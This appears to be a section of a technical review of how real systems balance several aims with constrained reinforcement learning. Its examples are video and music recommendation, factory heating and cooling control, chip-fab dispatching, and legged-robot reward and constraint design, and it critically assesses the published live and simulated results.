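Cai, Xue and colleagues (2023), in *Two-Stage Constrained Actor-Critic for Short Video Recommendation*, worked on how Kuaishou chooses the next video. Their main goal was watch time, with shares, downloads and comments as constraints. Cai, Zhan and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Short Video Recommendation*, explain that interactions "could be sacrificed mildly" for watch time because platforms compete for users' limited attention, whereas sharing a video on one platform doesn't stop anyone from sharing on another.

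A single mixed reward copes badly with these aims because they occur at very different rates. Every view produces some watch time, but in a public dataset from a large video app, only 1.6% of views led to a like and 0.24% to a comment. The frequent signal drowns out the rare ones. The team therefore trains in two stages. It first trains a policy that maximises interactions alone, then trains the main policy to maximise watch time while staying close to the first. With one interaction policy, the ideal main policy chooses each video with a probability proportional to:

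(interaction policy's probability) × exp( A / λ )

A is the extra watch time that the video should bring compared with the average, and λ sets how strict the constraint is. Suppose the interaction policy picks video X 80% of the time and video Y 20%, and A is 0 for X and 1 for Y. The main policy then picks Y 22% of the time when λ is 10, 40% when λ is 1, and 93% when λ is 0.25.

The method limits how far the main policy can move from another policy. This is meant to maintain interactions such as comments and shares, but the method doesn't set a minimum number of either. In the live test, interactions mostly held up. The team divided users at random, trained each policy for a couple of days, then froze it and measured the results within one day. The changes below are relative to the platform's supervised ranking system.

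| Policy | Watch time | Shares | Downloads | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single mixed reward | +0.309% | −0.707% | +0.153% | −1.313% |
| Interactions only | +0.117% | +5.008% | +1.952% | −0.101% |
| Two-stage | +0.379% | +3.376% | +1.733% | −0.619% |

The two-stage policy beat the mixed reward on every measure. Compared with the interactions-only policy, it raised watch time by about 0.26 percentage points but lowered shares by 1.6 points and comments by half a point. Kuaishou launched the two-stage version, which fits its priorities, but a company that cared more about sharing could reasonably have chosen the interactions-only policy.

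The effect of too strict a constraint is known only from recorded data. As the team raised λ to tighten the constraint, estimated watch time fell, as expected. Interactions improved at first but then fell too, so the strictest settings did worse on both measures. Cai and colleagues attribute this to the constraint interfering with learning. Another possible reason is that the main policy in this experiment had to stay close to four separate policies, and a compromise among them may match none of them well.

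The recorded data also included dislikes, which the live results leave out. In the estimates, the mixed reward raised dislikes by 28% compared with a policy that imitated the logs, while the two-stage method reduced them by 19%. The estimates also showed comments rising by 16% under the two-stage method, but comments fell in the live test, so the figures for dislikes may not hold in live use either.

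A company can also trade off its aims without training a policy at all. At Spotify, Moor, Kretschman and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Primal-Dual Decoding for Multiobjective Generative Recommender Systems*, wanted playlists to include a target amount of certain designated tracks. They left the existing model, which predicts the next track a person will play, as it was. They changed only the *decoding*, the step that turns the model's scores into a playlist. It picks tracks one at a time by the highest value of:

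relevance + λ × contribution to the target

After k tracks, the weight λ becomes:

λ = exp( −η × (designated tracks so far − k × target / playlist length) )

Suppose the target is 3 tracks out of 10 and the step size η is 0.5. The weight λ starts at 1. If the first track is a designated one, the playlist is ahead of schedule and λ drops to 0.70. If the next three tracks are ordinary, the playlist falls behind schedule and λ rises to 1.11. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier from constrained training, but here it adjusts within a single playlist. The method doesn't learn from rewards, so it isn't reinforcement learning, but it is a useful benchmark for teams considering reinforcement learning.

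In a live test with about a million users, the designated tracks' share of listening rose by 5.44% with the adjusted weight and 3.60% with a fixed one, relative to the unmodified system. A share of 10%, for example, would have risen to 10.54% or 10.36%. Total listening time did not fall. Moor and colleagues say the gain did not reduce user satisfaction, but people skipped 0.16% more tracks with the adjusted weight than with the unmodified system, and 0.42% more with the fixed one. They don't disclose which tracks were designated. The benefit to listeners would depend a lot on whether these were tracks by new artists or simply tracks the company preferred people to play.

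### How much a company's own test can establish

Few companies could detect a gain of 0.25%, even when it is real. By a common rule of thumb, each group in an A/B test needs about 16 × (s/δ)² users, where δ is the change to be detected, as a fraction of the average, and s is the measure's standard deviation divided by its average. If s is 2, detecting a change of 0.25% takes about 10 million users per group. A shop with 100,000 customers, half in each group, could reliably detect only changes of about 3.6% or more, so it could not tell whether Pinterest's method had given it the same gain as Pinterest.

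Large platforms have enough users for these tests, but their employees run the tests, write the papers and decide which results to publish. If a team tests twenty changes that have no effect, about one will look significant at the usual 5% level. Readers can't correct for this without knowing how many tests the team ran. LinkedIn's team deserves some credit for reporting the policy that did worse than the old system. Outsiders also can't repeat these tests, and they usually see only percentage changes. LinkedIn removed the values from its graphs because it considered them sensitive, so nobody outside the company can convert 0.24% into a number of people or an amount of money.

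Including more users in a test doesn't make up for running it only briefly. Kuaishou's one-day measurement can show that people watched for longer that day, but not whether they were glad they did or came back a month later. A coupon policy could seem to work for weeks while customers learn from it to wait for the next discount.

The most serious gap is that the companies measure visits, clicks and watch time, which are proxies for the customer's interest but also serve the company directly. A lower cost per click helps advertisers, but it doesn't show whether the people who saw the ads were better off. Of the live results above, the skip rate at Spotify comes closest to measuring annoyance, and it got slightly worse. Better measures need not be hard to collect. A notification service already records who turns notifications off, and a video app can count dislikes. Any platform can keep a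 small group of users on the old system for two months, as Pinterest did, and report both measures for them.

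## Factories and industrial plants: energy, process control and scheduling

A factory usually has only one heating system, so it can't compare two controllers side by side, as a large platform can with its campaigns. It has to test them at different times, while the weather and workload change. Each test also yields little data. A plant that records its sensors every five minutes collects about 300 examples a day, while Meta's bidding team had 1.2 billion decisions to learn from. Few trials on real plants have been published, so the failed ones are as informative as the successful ones.

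### A heating network in Darmstadt

The ETA Research Factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt is a testbed for industrial energy systems. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* describes how a learned policy ran its high-temperature heating network. Two combined heat and power units burn gas to produce heat and electricity, and a boiler burns gas to produce only heat. The controller can charge or discharge a storage tank, so the factory can run the two units when electricity prices are favourable and use the heat later. A second tank, the buffer, sits between the heat sources and the consumers, but the controller cannot operate it directly.

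The operators have five aims. They want low costs, low carbon dioxide emissions and high efficiency, meaning that as much of the gas and electricity as possible becomes useful energy. They want the top of the buffer to be at least 70°C when the factory is producing and 55°C otherwise. They also want the combined heat and power units to run for a long time between starts, because each start wears them; the manufacturer specifies an average of at least three hours.

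The reward is a weighted sum of monetary costs for electricity, gas and maintenance, and penalties for low temperatures, starts, short runs and ending a training run early. The team used the existing rule-based controller as a reference when setting the penalty weights. Efficiency and emissions have no separate terms, so they affect the reward only through fuel and power prices.

Every three minutes, the policy chooses one of three settings for each of four devices, which gives 81 combinations. The boiler and the two combined heat and power units can each be off or running at one of two temperatures, and the storage tank can charge, discharge or do nothing. The team took these settings from the existing rules. Using only a few fixed settings makes the real system steadier but may exclude the best ones. A mask keeps each combined heat and power unit running for at least three hours once it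 starts. If the temperature in the middle of the buffer leaves its safe range, which is 45 to 85°C during production, the existing rules take over until it returns.

The team trained the policy in a simulator and then compared it with the rules, both in simulation and on the real network.

| Measure | Rules, 90 simulated days | Learned, 90 simulated days | Rules, 3 real days | Learned, 3 real days |
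|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (ct/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall in supply temperature (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of the units (hours) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| CO₂ (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1,839 | −1,345 | −95 | −297 |

In simulation, the learned policy cut costs by 18%. On the real network, it cost 4% more than the rules, and the supply temperature fell short by 3.5 °C, compared with 1.1 °C under the rules. It did better only on emissions, by about 1%.

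The simulated units also started more often, a drawback that is not visible in the total reward. Their mean runtime per start fell from 15.6 hours to 4.4, which means about 227 starts per 1,000 hours of operation instead of 64. The reward includes a penalty for each start, but savings elsewhere outweighed it, so the total improved by 27%.

The trade may still have been a good one. The average run of 4.4 hours meets the manufacturer's minimum, and the policy left one of the two units off, so the number of starts may have grown by less than these rates suggest. But the value of the trade depends on the real cost of a start, and the penalty's weight is only the team's estimate of that cost. An operator who considers ten-hour runs essential should make them a constraint.

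On the real network, the runtimes were nearly equal. But one unit can complete only six or seven runs of that length in three days, so this is weak evidence that the wear problem had gone away.

### Why the simulated gain disappeared

The policy behaved in much the same way in both settings. It never used the second combined heat and power unit, and it constantly charged or discharged the storage tank, switching frequently between the two. This made the system steadier because more stored heat was available to absorb changes, but the policy did not take advantage of swings in electricity prices.

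The Darmstadt team suggests three related reasons. The policy had no forecasts, so it couldn't anticipate favourable prices. The reward's weights, combined with the delay before savings appear, may have given too little support to long-term savings. The discount factor also gave too little weight to the future. Short time steps make the discounting problem worse. Twelve hours is 240 three-minute steps, so with a discount factor of 0.99, for example, a saving twelve hours away would count for only 9% of its value.

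These reasons explain why the policy missed savings in both settings, but not why it beat the rules in one and lost to them in the other. The simulator more likely caused that difference. Even after the team calibrated it with real measurements, its totals over a two-day check were off by 6% for electricity and 5% for gas. Several fitted parameters ended up at the edge of their allowed range, which suggests they were compensating for an error in the model or the measurements.

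Accurate energy totals are also a poor guide to the temperature at the top of a tank. Hot water forms layers, so three sensors per tank can't show exactly how much heat is left. A policy that relies on constantly charging and discharging a tank is probably very sensitive to this uncertainty. The fallback offered little protection because it responds to the temperature in the middle of the buffer and allows 45°C there during production. The supply can therefore be well below 70°C without triggering it.

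The trial lasted only three days, too short to cover a weekly cycle, let alone a season. The team could give both controllers the same heat demand and production schedule, which few working factories could do, but not the same starting temperatures. A controller that starts with a hot tank needs less gas, and over three days that alone might explain a difference of 0.3 ct/kWh. The gap in supply temperature is harder to explain this way. The result shows that this policy transferred poorly from its simulator, but it doesn't rule out using reinforcement learning to run a heating network.

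The trial was part of a larger benchmark accepted by the journal *Advances in Applied Energy*. Lademann, Clement and colleagues (2026) released the benchmark's data in April in *Supplementary Material*. On the same network, they also ran model predictive control and a market-based controller in which devices bid for heat in a local auction. The comparison above covers only the rules and the learned policy, so it doesn't show whether either alternative did better.

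### Cooling a campus and a shopping complex

The strongest positive evidence comes from *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022). A team from DeepMind, Google and the building-equipment company Trane controlled the chillers supplying cold water to a university campus and to a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Every five minutes, the controller chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and which pumps to run.

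Luo and colleagues found it very hard to get penalty values from the people who ran the buildings, so they didn't use a weighted sum. The reward is simply the energy used, counted as negative, and everything else is a limit. There are 59 limits on the settings themselves and 24 on what the sensors will read afterwards. At each step, the software generates up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. A group of neural networks, trained separately on the same data, predicts the energy use and sensor readings for each one. The software discards a combination if:

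average prediction + α × spread of the predictions > limit

Suppose that the water must stay at or below 8°C and α is 1. One combination has a predicted temperature of 7.6°C with a spread of 0.5°C, and another has 7.8°C with a spread of 0.1°C. Adding the spread to each prediction gives 8.1°C and 7.9°C, so the software rejects the first combination and keeps the second, on which the networks agree more closely. It then usually picks the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again adding a margin for disagreement, but occasionally it explores.

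The old controller's logs caused an unexpected problem because the controller followed fixed rules and hardly ever changed many of its settings. The networks therefore learned to predict energy use from conditions such as weather and load without using the settings. Their prediction errors were still small, but they were useless for choosing settings.

The team addressed this with a few dozen tests based on engineering knowledge. For example, two chillers use more energy than one at a low load of about 200 tons of cooling, but less at 800 tons. A test changes the number of chillers in a recorded example and checks whether the prediction moves in the right direction by about the right amount. The team used the combined score on these tests as its main criterion for launching a new version. It also dropped the old controller's logs from training, although they were about ten times as large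 as the data from the learned controller's own operation.

Each live test lasted three months. The learned controller and Trane's rules alternated daily, and the team ignored the first two hours after every switch, then compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. The learned controller used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the complex. Trane's rules were a fair baseline because engineers had tuned them before the trial. The learned controller stayed within most of its limits about as often as the rules did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and others banned settings that Trane's rules used routinely, so the team corrected them during the tests.

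Savings over a full year could be lower than in the tests, which ran between the hottest and coolest parts of the year. The learned controller saved least when it was hot and the load was high, because the equipment then runs near full capacity and the controller has few options.

It's also debatable how much of the success is due to reinforcement learning. Hand-written rules decided how many chillers to run, because a chiller could switch on or off at most once every two hours, and the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead for everything else. The method is close to short-term prediction followed by a search. Rawat counts these trials as reinforcement learning but won't count Google's earlier data-centre cooling unless a public first-hand source shows that its controller was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues describe their core algorithm as similar to the one in the data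 centres, so the dispute may be partly about what to call the method.

The companies that built the system also measured the savings. Rawat's 2026 survey describes the work as two field experiments, not a broad, lasting rollout.

### A distillation column at a Japanese chemical company

The best-known case of continued use is a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese maker of synthetic rubber and related materials. Distillation separates liquids by boiling point, and here steam supplies the heat. The automation company Yokogawa provided the learning algorithm. According to European Rubber Journal's *ENEOS Materials*, a first continuous test lasted 35 days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* describes a revised version that started in April 2022, after a maintenance shutdown, and operated two valves over the following year. Yokogawa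 (2023) announced in March that ENEOS Materials had formally adopted the system. The companies call this the first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant.

Yokogawa says the system reduced steam use and carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control, and eliminated products that failed to meet specifications. Yokogawa sells the technology and provides no independent measurements to support these claims.

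The choice of column probably helps explain such a large figure. In Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura says the company did not want to replace PID or advanced process control where they already worked well. It looked for a process with useful data where operators still had to step in often. The baseline was therefore manual control, and a well-tuned automatic controller might also have saved a lot of steam. A column like this is still a sensible first project for a company.

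| System | Compared with | Length | Result | Who measured it | Latest reported status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darmstadt heating | Rules | 3 days | 4% higher cost, cooler supply | University team | Research trial |
| Campus cooling | Tuned rules | 3 months | 9% less energy | DeepMind, Google, Trane | Field experiment |
| Complex cooling | Tuned rules | 3 months | 13% less energy | DeepMind, Google, Trane | Field experiment |
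| ENEOS column | Manual control | Nearly a year before adoption | 40% less steam | ENEOS, Yokogawa | Routine use, according to Yokogawa |

### Choosing the next lot in a chip factory

A chip factory, or *fab*, makes chips on silicon wafers, which move through the factory in groups called lots. *Dispatching* means choosing which waiting lot a machine should process next. *Semiconductor Fab Scheduling with Self-Supervised and Reinforcement Learning* (Tassel, Kovács and colleagues, 2023) uses a public simulation called SMT2020, in which the fab has over 1,000 machines, each product needs at least 500 steps, and lots return to the same machines many times.

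Three aims often conflict in a fab: high throughput, on-time delivery, and starting the next step for some lots within a fixed time. In SMT2020, for instance, such a limit applies after dry etching. Suppose a machine is set up for product A, and that processing a lot and switching products each take one hour. Three A lots are waiting, one of which has just been etched and must start within two hours. There is also one B lot, due in two hours.

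| Order | All four lots finished after | B lot | Etched lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, etched A, A, A | 6 hours | On time | Waits 3 hours, over the limit |
| Etched A, A, A, B | 5 hours | 3 hours late | Starts at once |
| Etched A, B, A, A | 6 hours | 1 hour late | Starts at once |

No order in the table is best on every measure. Fabs usually settle such conflicts with a ranked list of rules. SMT2020's rules put lots with a queue limit first, then high-priority lots, then lots that need no change of setup. Remaining ties go to the lot that arrived first or has the lowest *critical ratio*, the time left until its due date divided by its remaining processing time. These rules produce the second order in the table if all the lots have the same priority, and the third if B is a high-priority lot.

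The rules take seconds to apply, but they were written for typical conditions and account for only one machine at a time, even though finishing a lot early is pointless if the next machine is broken. Calculating the best plan for the whole fab is also impractical. Stöckermann, Südfeld and colleagues (2025) point out in *Scalability of Reinforcement Learning Methods for Dispatching in Semiconductor Frontend Fabs* that even if a solver could plan a realistic fab within a few hours, the plan would be out of date after some minutes.

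Tassel and colleagues trained a network to score every waiting lot from features such as its critical ratio, how long it has waited and whether a machine with the right setup is free. Lots go to machines in order of score. The researchers judged each simulated training run by its late lots, including unfinished lots that were on course to be late. If these unfinished lots weren't counted, a policy could do well by finishing the easy lots and leaving the fab in disorder just after the measured period. The learned dispatcher beat the ranked rules in SMT2020.

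Stöckermann and colleagues, several of them from the chipmaker Infineon, tested whether such gains also occur on industry data. Their best method, *evolution strategies*, makes many slightly altered copies of a network, runs each one through a simulation, and shifts the network towards the copies that did best. It needs only one score per run, so it doesn't have to identify which of thousands of decisions caused a delay. On the public models, it reduced lateness by a double-digit percentage and raised throughput by a single-digit one, but on the industry data the improvements were at most 4% and 1%.

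Dispatching is harder with the industry data than with SMT2020 because the data include more than ten times as many products and because machines of the same type can't all do the same jobs. Experts had also tuned the existing rules separately for each group of machines, and these rules were the hardest to beat. A 1% gain would be valuable in such an expensive factory, but a gain in simulation might not carry over to the real factory. The Darmstadt simulator, for example, was off by 5% or more on simple energy totals.

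*Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (Yeganeh, Shekari and colleagues, 2026) describes one policy trained to dispatch for an entire fab. The researchers, from Politecnico di Milano and the chipmaker STMicroelectronics, used detailed simulations of real operating scenarios and report consistent gains in throughput and in the share of time machines are busy.

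The reward has two parts. The first responds to each decision and penalises long processing, idle machines and time spent beyond corrosion limits. The second tracks recent changes in wafer movements and machine use across the fab, since a decision's effect on the whole system may not show until thousands of decisions later. A separate check blocks actions that would break hard limits, so the policy doesn't have to learn every limit from penalties.

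The reward has no term for late orders, so the gains in throughput don't show that customers would get their chips on time. The penalty for long processing could also favour quick jobs while slow ones wait, unless the rest of the reward corrects this. Yeganeh and colleagues rescale every term to the same average and spread before weighting it. This removes the mixed units, but each weight then applies to the typical fluctuation in its term. If machine use hardly varies in the data, a tiny change in it counts as much as a large change in idle time.

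All three chip studies are simulations, like Amazon's work on warehouse containers, and none reports a learned policy dispatching lots in a working fab. The review of 196 factory studies discussed at the start also found no sustained live deployment in production planning. A chipmaker might keep such a system secret, but there is no documented case here comparable to the cooling trials or the distillation column.

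### Why many plants keep model predictive control

*Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual control hierarchy in chemical plants. A slow optimisation layer at the top chooses economic targets. Below it, model predictive control plans how to reach them within the limits, and PID loops at the bottom move the valves. Replacing model predictive control with a learned policy means giving up a widely used method that already handles several aims and limits together.

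Model predictive control is usually criticized for needing a separate model for every site. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025), which tested both methods in an occupied house, identifies this engineering effort as the reason model predictive control is hard to use widely. Luo and colleagues chose reinforcement learning partly to avoid making a detailed physical model of each building.

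But learning doesn't always avoid that work. The Darmstadt team had to build and calibrate a detailed simulator before training, and a plant with a good simulator already has part of what model predictive control needs. Luo and colleagues had no simulator, but they spent a lot of time cleaning data, choosing 50 of 176 sensor readings, writing tests and negotiating limits with facility managers. Their second site went faster because they had a checklist from the first, but they say the engineering needed for each building must still fall a lot before the method can be used more widely.

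If the operator lowers a temperature limit or the electricity tariff changes, an engineer can often enter the new value in a predictive controller the same day. A reinforcement learning policy with the old value built into its reward may need retraining, which the Darmstadt team expects to include a new search for training settings. Luo and colleagues' design is an exception because its software applies the limits outside the networks when it chooses an action.

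Speed was the main advantage of a trained policy in the earlier factory examples, but it matters less for heat because a controller that acts every few minutes has time to calculate. Predictive control can also handle on/off decisions. In *Experimental validation of mixed-integer Model Predictive Control for energy management*, Fallmann, Stanger and colleagues (2025) implemented a version that does this in a working food-processing plant.

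Operators also have to trust the controller. The Darmstadt policy never used one of its two combined heat and power units, and an operator used to running both would reasonably want to know why. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) reports that reinforcement learning had found only niche uses in the process industries, and that a common obstacle was the difficulty of interpreting purely data-driven methods. Machine learning had spread much further in *soft sensors*, which estimate quantities that are hard to measure directly. An operator can check such an estimate against a laboratory sample before acting on it.

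### Learning on top of PID loops

A plant can also combine the two approaches. In Darmstadt and in the cooling trials, the learned controller chose which equipment to run and set its targets, while conventional local loops handled the remaining control. The policy could still waste energy or choose a poor target, but it didn't have to learn how to operate each valve.

Bloor and colleagues use learning one level lower. Their network reads the state of a chemical reactor and sets the strength of a PID controller, which then calculates the action:

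action = K·e + (K/τᵢ) × (sum of errors so far) + K·τ_d × (change in error)

Here e is the current distance from the target, K sets the overall strength, and τᵢ and τ_d set the weights of the accumulated error and the latest change in error. Suppose K is 3, τᵢ is 10 and τ_d is 2. The temperature is 2 degrees below target, the errors so far add up to 5, and the error has just shrunk by 0.5. The action is then 6 + 1.5 − 3 = 4.5, which might be a percentage change in a valve's position. If the network doubles K, the action becomes 9. Pinterest's bidding system works in a similar way, but changes its settings only once a day.

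A fixed PID controller that works well at one temperature can be sluggish or unstable at another, because a reactor's response changes with its operating conditions. In a hybrid controller, a trained network adjusts the PID settings to account for this, while the PID formula still responds to the error in conditions the network has never seen. In simulation, the hybrid followed its targets better than either a fixed PID controller or an ordinary learned policy, especially at targets outside the training range, and coped better with disturbances missing from training. These results don't guarantee stability on a real reactor, where changing the settings too quickly can cause oscillations. A plant would need to limit both the range of the settings and how fast they change.

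Bloor and colleagues also describe an earlier, simpler design by other researchers, in which the learned policy is a PID controller and training only finds its settings. This controller can run on a plant's existing control hardware, and an engineer can compare the new settings with the old ones before switching it on.

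## Robots: walking, handling and learning on the job

Learned walking controllers also use simple feedback loops. The policy picks a target angle for each joint 50 or 100 times a second, and a much faster loop calculates the motor torque. Engineers cannot specify the right angles for every patch of rough ground, so they have to define good walking through a reward with many terms.

### What goes into a walking reward

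In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) built a conventional reward with twelve terms to compare with their method.

| Purpose | Terms |
|---|---|
| Do the task | Match the commanded speed and turning rate |
| Protect the machine | Body contact, joint speed, joint acceleration, joint torque, abrupt changes in the action |
| Walk naturally | Time each foot spends in the air, slipping, foot height, distance from a standard pose, hip movement, unwanted body movement |

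Earlier controllers that the team, from the Korean university KAIST, compared had between 6 and 14 terms, and finding the weights often took several months. The team's own method keeps only three terms in the reward, which are enough to show how a weight can go wrong:

reward = −k₁ × (speed error)² − k₂ × (torque)² − k₃ × (jerkiness of the action)²

The weights for Raibo, a four-legged robot, were 10, 0.005 and 0.06. Suppose the command is to walk at 1 m/s. The best behaviour is the one with the lowest total cost. The torque figures below are invented.

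| Behaviour | Speed cost | Torque² | Total, k₂ = 0.005 | Total, k₂ = 0.02 | Total, k₂ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 10 | 200 | 11 | 14 | **20** |
| Shuffle at 0.5 m/s | 2.5 | 400 | 4.5 | **10.5** | 22.5 |
| Walk at 1 m/s | 0 | 800 | **4** | 16 | 40 |

The robot walks when the torque penalty has a low weight in the reward, shuffles when the weight is higher, and doesn't move when it is higher still. In this example, shuffling already earns more reward than walking at a weight of 0.00625, only 25% above the weight that produced walking. A robot of the same shape and twice the mass needs about twice the torque, which quadruples the torque penalty. The heavier robot would therefore shuffle under the same reward that made the first one walk.

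The third term discourages shaking. Suppose the policy flips all twelve joint targets back and forth by 0.1 radians at every step. Under the team's formula, this lowers the reward by 0.036, about as much as a speed error of 6 cm/s does. If shaking helps the simulated robot follow its speed command well enough to gain more than 0.036 in reward, training will favour it, and on a real robot the motors will vibrate.

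The team showed the tuning process on a simulated robot that already moved forward but scraped its body on the ground, slipped, and had the wrong gait. With rewards alone, fixing these problems took nine rounds of training. The weight on body contact had to rise from 1 to 10,000 to work. The same weight on slipping cut the score for forward speed from 0.96 to 0.78, so the engineer reduced it to 1,000, and adding a term for the gait then made the slipping slightly worse again. With constraints, tuning took three rounds, one per problem, and the final robot was a little faster and slipped less. The comparison probably overstates the advantage of constraints, because the engineer happened to choose workable limits the first time and mostly changed the weights a hundredfold at a time.

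### Limits in place of weights

Kim and colleagues state everything else as eleven constraints. Six apply to how often something happens. For example, the body may touch the ground at most 2.5% of the time. The others apply to averages, such as a foot slipping at no more than 0.2 m/s. Where the Lagrangian methods described earlier put a price on violations, this one adds a logarithm for each limit:

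score = J(π) + Σ ln( d − J_C(π) ) / t

The logarithmic term discourages increases in the cost J_C more strongly as J_C approaches the limit d. With t at 100, the size of its gradient with respect to J_C is 0.01 when the remaining margin is 1, and 1 when the margin is 0.01. A limit that the robot easily meets therefore has almost no effect on training.

An untrained robot breaks most of the limits, so its margin below them is negative, and a negative number has no logarithm. The software therefore sets a temporary limit just above the robot's current level. If the body touches the ground 30% of the time, the temporary limit is 30.05%. This limit falls as the robot improves until it reaches the real one.

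The team trained seven robots in simulation, from an 11 kg four-legged machine to a human-sized two-legged one. Of the three reward weights, only the torque weight changed between robots, but it varied by a factor of 30, in addition to an automatic correction for each robot's mass. Several limits also changed with the robot's size and shape.

Only two of the seven, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, walked outside the simulator. They crossed, without cameras, slippery hills, stairs, loose planks and piles of leaves. Over about 25 minutes of recorded outdoor walking, 0.2% of Raibo's joint readings exceeded the torque limit, well under the permitted 2.5%. Because the robot has twelve joints, though, at least one could have been over the limit for as much as 2.4% of the time, or about 36 seconds.

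The constraints helped most when the team moved to a new robot. In simulation, the twelve-term reward tuned for Raibo produced a poor walking controller for ANYmal C, which is twice as heavy and has differently shaped legs. The version with constraints worked about as well on both robots. On Raibo itself, the controller trained with the twelve-term reward followed speed commands more accurately until the team changed the shape of the speed term in its own reward, which made the two about equal.

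### Ending the reward in proportion to the violation

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT* (short for Constraints as Terminations), use a simpler method, which takes a few extra lines of code in a standard training program. Any violation shrinks all the reward from that moment on:

maximise E[ Σₜ ( γ(1 − δ₀) × γ(1 − δ₁) × … × γ(1 − δₜ) ) × rₜ ]

Here δ is the probability that the reward ends at a given step. It depends on the worst violation at that step:

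δ = max over constraints of p × min( violation / largest recent violation, 1 )

Here p is the highest probability that a constraint can produce. It is 1 for limits the robot must never break, such as keeping its body off the ground. For the other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training. Suppose a joint with a torque limit of 3 newton-metres uses 3.6, the largest recent excess is 1.2, and p is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, and the policy keeps 87.5% of its reward from that step onwards. If the excess lasts for ten steps, a fifth of a second, 26% is left.

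The simulated robot continues after a violation, so the policy can learn to recover. When the team set p to 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, probably because an untrained robot always breaks some limit and so never receives any reward. The method also requires rewards that are zero or positive. If every reward were a penalty, as in the three-term formula above, ending the rewards early would raise the robot's total reward, and it would learn to break its limits.

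The team trained two versions for Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. One was rewarded for following speed commands. In the other, following the commands was a constraint, and the robot had to stay within 0.2 m/s of the commanded speed. On the real robot, each version made 40 attempts at each obstacle. Violations are the share of time that any joint exceeded its torque limit.

| Obstacle | Success, speed as reward | Violations | Success, speed as constraint | Violations |
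|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stairs, forwards | 100% | 0.08% | 97.5% | 0.5% |
| Stairs, sideways | 42.5% | 0.3% | 85% | 1.8% |
| Slope | 97.5% | 0.3% | 95% | 1.2% |
| High platform | 77.5% | 1.1% | 85% | 3.4% |
| Average | 79.4% | 0.5% | 90.6% | 1.7% |

Stating the whole task as constraints raised both success and violations. Almost all of the gain in success came from the sideways stairs, which the robot often would not climb under the reward version. On the other three obstacles, the two versions succeeded 110 and 111 times out of 120. Violations at least tripled on every obstacle, so the reward version may be the better choice for a robot whose motors are expensive to replace and that never has to climb sideways.

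Chane-Sane and colleagues suggest that the second version explores unsafe movements more readily to meet the speed limit. The formula for δ may also explain this, because it counts only the worst violation. A robot that is already too slow can therefore exceed its torque limit without increasing δ, as long as the torque violation alone would give a smaller δ.

Cameras around the room tracked the robot, and the software looked up the ground beneath it on a map prepared in advance, so the trial did not test vision. A robot that had to measure the stairs itself would probably do worse.

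### A task with no reward at all

*Constraints as Rewards* (Ishihara, Takasugi and colleagues at Sony, 2025) replaces the reward entirely with constraints. The robot, Tachyon 3, has six telescopic legs with wheels, and its task was to stand up from any starting pose. The policy maximises a sum of constraint terms, weighted by Lagrange multipliers instead of hand-set weights.

Under the constraints, the robot must end in the right pose with its body level, must not fall or touch the floor with its body, and must not swing its legs faster than 2 radians per second. The simulated results show why the list of constraints needs to be complete. Adding the rule against touching the floor raised the fastest leg swing from 3.0 to 8.9 radians per second, because no constraint limited leg speed yet. Adding that limit brought it down to 1.1.

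None of the team's five hand-designed rewards made the simulated robot stand up properly, but the team doesn't claim that no reward could. Constraints as Terminations also failed in Sony's test, and a separate test on a pendulum suggests that it can't learn from constraints that apply only at the last step. The real Tachyon 3 stood up from all 19 poses the team tried, which is encouraging but still consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 15%.

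The approach suits tasks that are either done or not done, but not tasks such as walking as fast as possible. For those, the Sony team suggests combining constraints with a reward.

Some movements need different aims at different moments. A robot doing a back-flip should crouch, then leave the ground spinning, then stop moving, so no fixed set of weights fits the whole movement. *Stage-Wise Reward Shaping for Acrobatic Robots* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) splits the back-flip into five stages with separate rewards and limits. The crouch stage rewards a body height of 20 cm, for example, while the jump stage rewards backward rotation and height up to 50 cm. The air stage begins when all four feet have left the ground, and the landing stage begins when a foot touches it again. A real Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, performed the back-flip, a sideways roll and a walk on two legs.

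### What engineers still set by hand

With all of these methods, the engineer still has to set the limits. Some come from the manufacturer, and the KAIST team could read the permitted torque and joint speed from each robot's description file. Others, such as how high a foot should lift or how far the body may tilt, are a matter of judgement. The team set its limits on slipping and unwanted body movement after looking at training logs. This is still trial and error, but the engineer adjusts limits in physical units, such as metres per second, instead of abstract weights.

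A limit can also suit some terrain but not all. Solo-12 had to keep its body level and its hips close to a standard angle, but only on flat ground. When the team enforced these rules everywhere, average success on the obstacles fell from 79.4% to 34.4%, because a robot can't climb a platform as high as its own body without tilting.

Engineers also choose how strictly to enforce each limit during training. The stage-wise method still needs weights to balance its rewards and hand-written rules for changing stage.

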